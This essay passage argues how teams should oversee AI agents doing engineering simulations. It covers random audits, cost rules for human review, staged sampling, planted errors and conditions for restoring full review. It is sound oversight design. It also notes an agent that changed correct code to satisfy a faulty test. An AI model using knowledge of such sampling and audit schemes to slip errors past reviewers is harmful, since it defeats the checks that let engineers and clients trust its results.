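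The engineer should also check the top-ranked designs closely. Suppose two of the 200 runs contain an error that makes the terrace look calmer than it is. Those two designs will tend to rank near the top, so the designs the developer is most likely to choose are also the most likely to be wrong. Repeating the best few on a finer mesh with a freshly written input deck would expose many such errors. The random audit is more useful for detecting widespread errors. Ten random runs have only about a 10% chance of including one of the two faulty ones, but they would have about a 90% chance of including at least one faulty run if a fifth of all runs were faulty.

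The study of kitchen fumes needs much more of the specialist's time. The agent might leave the changing density of the air out of the equation for the fumes, as both assistants did with methane in the graphene study, and the simulation could still converge. If a wrong conclusion would waste 60 hours, and a specialist reviewing the choice of physical models finds a serious mistake in 30% of first studies, that review is worth up to 18 hours. If a second specialist would find a mistake that the first missed in another 5% of studies, the second review is worth up to three hours.

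When there is only one study of this kind, the engineer has no other runs to sample but can sample the inputs. If one in ten values is wrong, checking ten at random gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one error. If the engineer finds a wrong value that the agent copied from a tutorial, they would then check the other values from that tutorial.

For the safety decision, suppose the council treats a serious injury as equivalent to 20,000 hours of work. An independent simulation that takes 40 hours is then worth running if it prevents such an injury in more than one study in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the consultant would need about 1,500 studies in which the check prevented no such injury. Few consultants have that many, so hardly any can show that the check is unnecessary, and it should stay. A standard or contract may require it regardless. The engineer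 who approves the study should not have built it.

A random audit can't replace the review in this case, but it can test the reviewers. Another firm could repeat one in 20 approved studies without seeing the original result. Once the buildings are up, the council could also compare the simulations with wind measurements at randomly chosen entrances.

### The case for full automation

In the eighth project in OpenAI's field report, a person wrote the first prompt and did almost nothing after that. The task was to speed up HI.SIM, which simulates the output of DNA sequencing machines. The agent built its own tests and had to keep the output byte-for-byte identical to the original program's. The new version took about 31% less time to run.

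A byte-for-byte comparison takes almost no effort and immediately reveals any difference in the output. Suppose an engineer who spent an hour reviewing each such job would find an error in one of every 200, and each error would take 10 hours to fix. By the cost rule, each review would save an average of three minutes, a twentieth of the time it takes. The engineer's time would be better spent on the study of kitchen fumes.

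Simulation teams have similar jobs, such as moving a tested case to a new computer, converting files or repeating an old calculation after a software update. Full automation can also make sense for early screening, where a later, more detailed study checks the promising designs anyway. That study will probably reveal a mistake that made a bad design look good, but it won't reveal one that made a good design look bad, because the developer will already have dropped that design. The team should therefore include a few rejected designs in the detailed study.

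Good tests for new work are harder to find. Identical output shows that the new program behaves like the old one on the tested cases, where it also reproduces any mistakes the old one makes. In another of the eight projects, an agent added new methods to bayesm, a statistics package. The first versions gave plausible overall results but had defects that appeared only when people ran further tests, including some on simulated data with known answers.

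A faulty automatic test can also mislead an agent. An agent working on HelixForge, a tool that inserts known mutations into DNA data, changed its program because a faulty test had reported an imbalance. Without human supervision, an agent could keep changing correct code until it passes a faulty test.

A team can remove the person once its check leaves so few serious errors that the person's time would be more useful elsewhere. The check doesn't have to be perfect, because engineers make such mistakes too.

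### How to withdraw review gradually

A team that starts using an agent doesn't know $p$ yet, but it can estimate it by running the old and new ways of working in parallel. The agent completes each study and the software saves its answer, but the engineer still does a full review, or an independent study, before anything goes to the client. The team records every error that only the engineer found and estimates what each would have cost. This stage takes more work than the old way, and the team should treat the extra work as part of measuring $p$.

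Suppose the engineer finds errors in three of 60 studies that had passed all the programmed checks. The best estimate of $p$ is 5%, so an hour-long check is worthwhile if an escaped error loses the team more than 20 hours. But the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 13.7%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 7 to 58 hours. If an escaped error loses the team 15 hours, the team can't yet tell whether to stop checking and should collect more studies before deciding.

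After that, the team can move to sampling, in which an engineer checks a random share $r$ of the studies. The average cost per study is then

$$rc+(1-r)pL$$

This is linear in $r$, so if $p$ never changed, it would always be lowest when the team checks either everything or nothing. The reason to check one study in ten is that $p$ can change, and a team that checks nothing won't find out.

Sampling reveals such changes slowly. Say a model update raises the share of faulty studies to 10%, and engineers find 80% of the faults in the studies they check. If they check one study in ten, the average number of studies until they find the first fault is

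$$\frac{1}{0.1\times0.1\times0.8}=125$$

By then, 11 or 12 faulty studies will have gone out on average. With a full review, they would find the first fault after about 12 studies, and most likely none would have gone out before that. The team should therefore return to full review whenever it knows that something important has changed, without waiting for the sample to show a problem. The conditions should be in writing before the team reduces its checks:

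- a new version of the language model, harness or solver;
- a request outside the range that the parallel runs covered, such as a new kind of physics;
- a serious error in the random sample, or a complaint that turns out to be right;
- a more important use of the results, for example when an early design study becomes evidence for a safety decision.

Software should choose the studies for review at random after the agent has finished. If engineers choose them, they may pick the ones that look odd and miss errors that look plausible. They can review odd-looking studies too, but should count them separately, because the team can't use them to estimate how common errors are in the rest. The team can also plant known errors among the studies for review. If an engineer finds 16 of 20, the team can estimate that engineer's catch rate at 80%. The planted errors also give engineers practice now that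 real errors have become rare.

When the sample reveals an error, the team has to trace every result that depends on it. OpenAI had to do this after publishing a collection of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others.

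Teams should also decide when to end review separately for each kind of task. The agents did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding tasks, but a team that relied on OpenAI's average success rate of 46% would treat the two alike. For the wind study, the team might stop reviewing unit conversions after a month and reduce its mesh checks after a year, but always review which buildings to include in the model.

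Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Validation is harder when software is easy to produce, because several groups can each build their own version of the same tool, and then no version gets enough expert attention. To avoid this, two of the projects in OpenAI's field report put their changes into the original software. A third wrote a replacement for STAR, a genetics program that nobody actively maintained any more, and handed it to a consortium so that support wouldn't depend on one person.

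An automated simulation workflow needs an owner for the same reason, even if nobody reviews its individual runs. The owner keeps the test cases up to date, reads the results of the random audits and has the authority to bring back full review. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the team should go back to checking every study.
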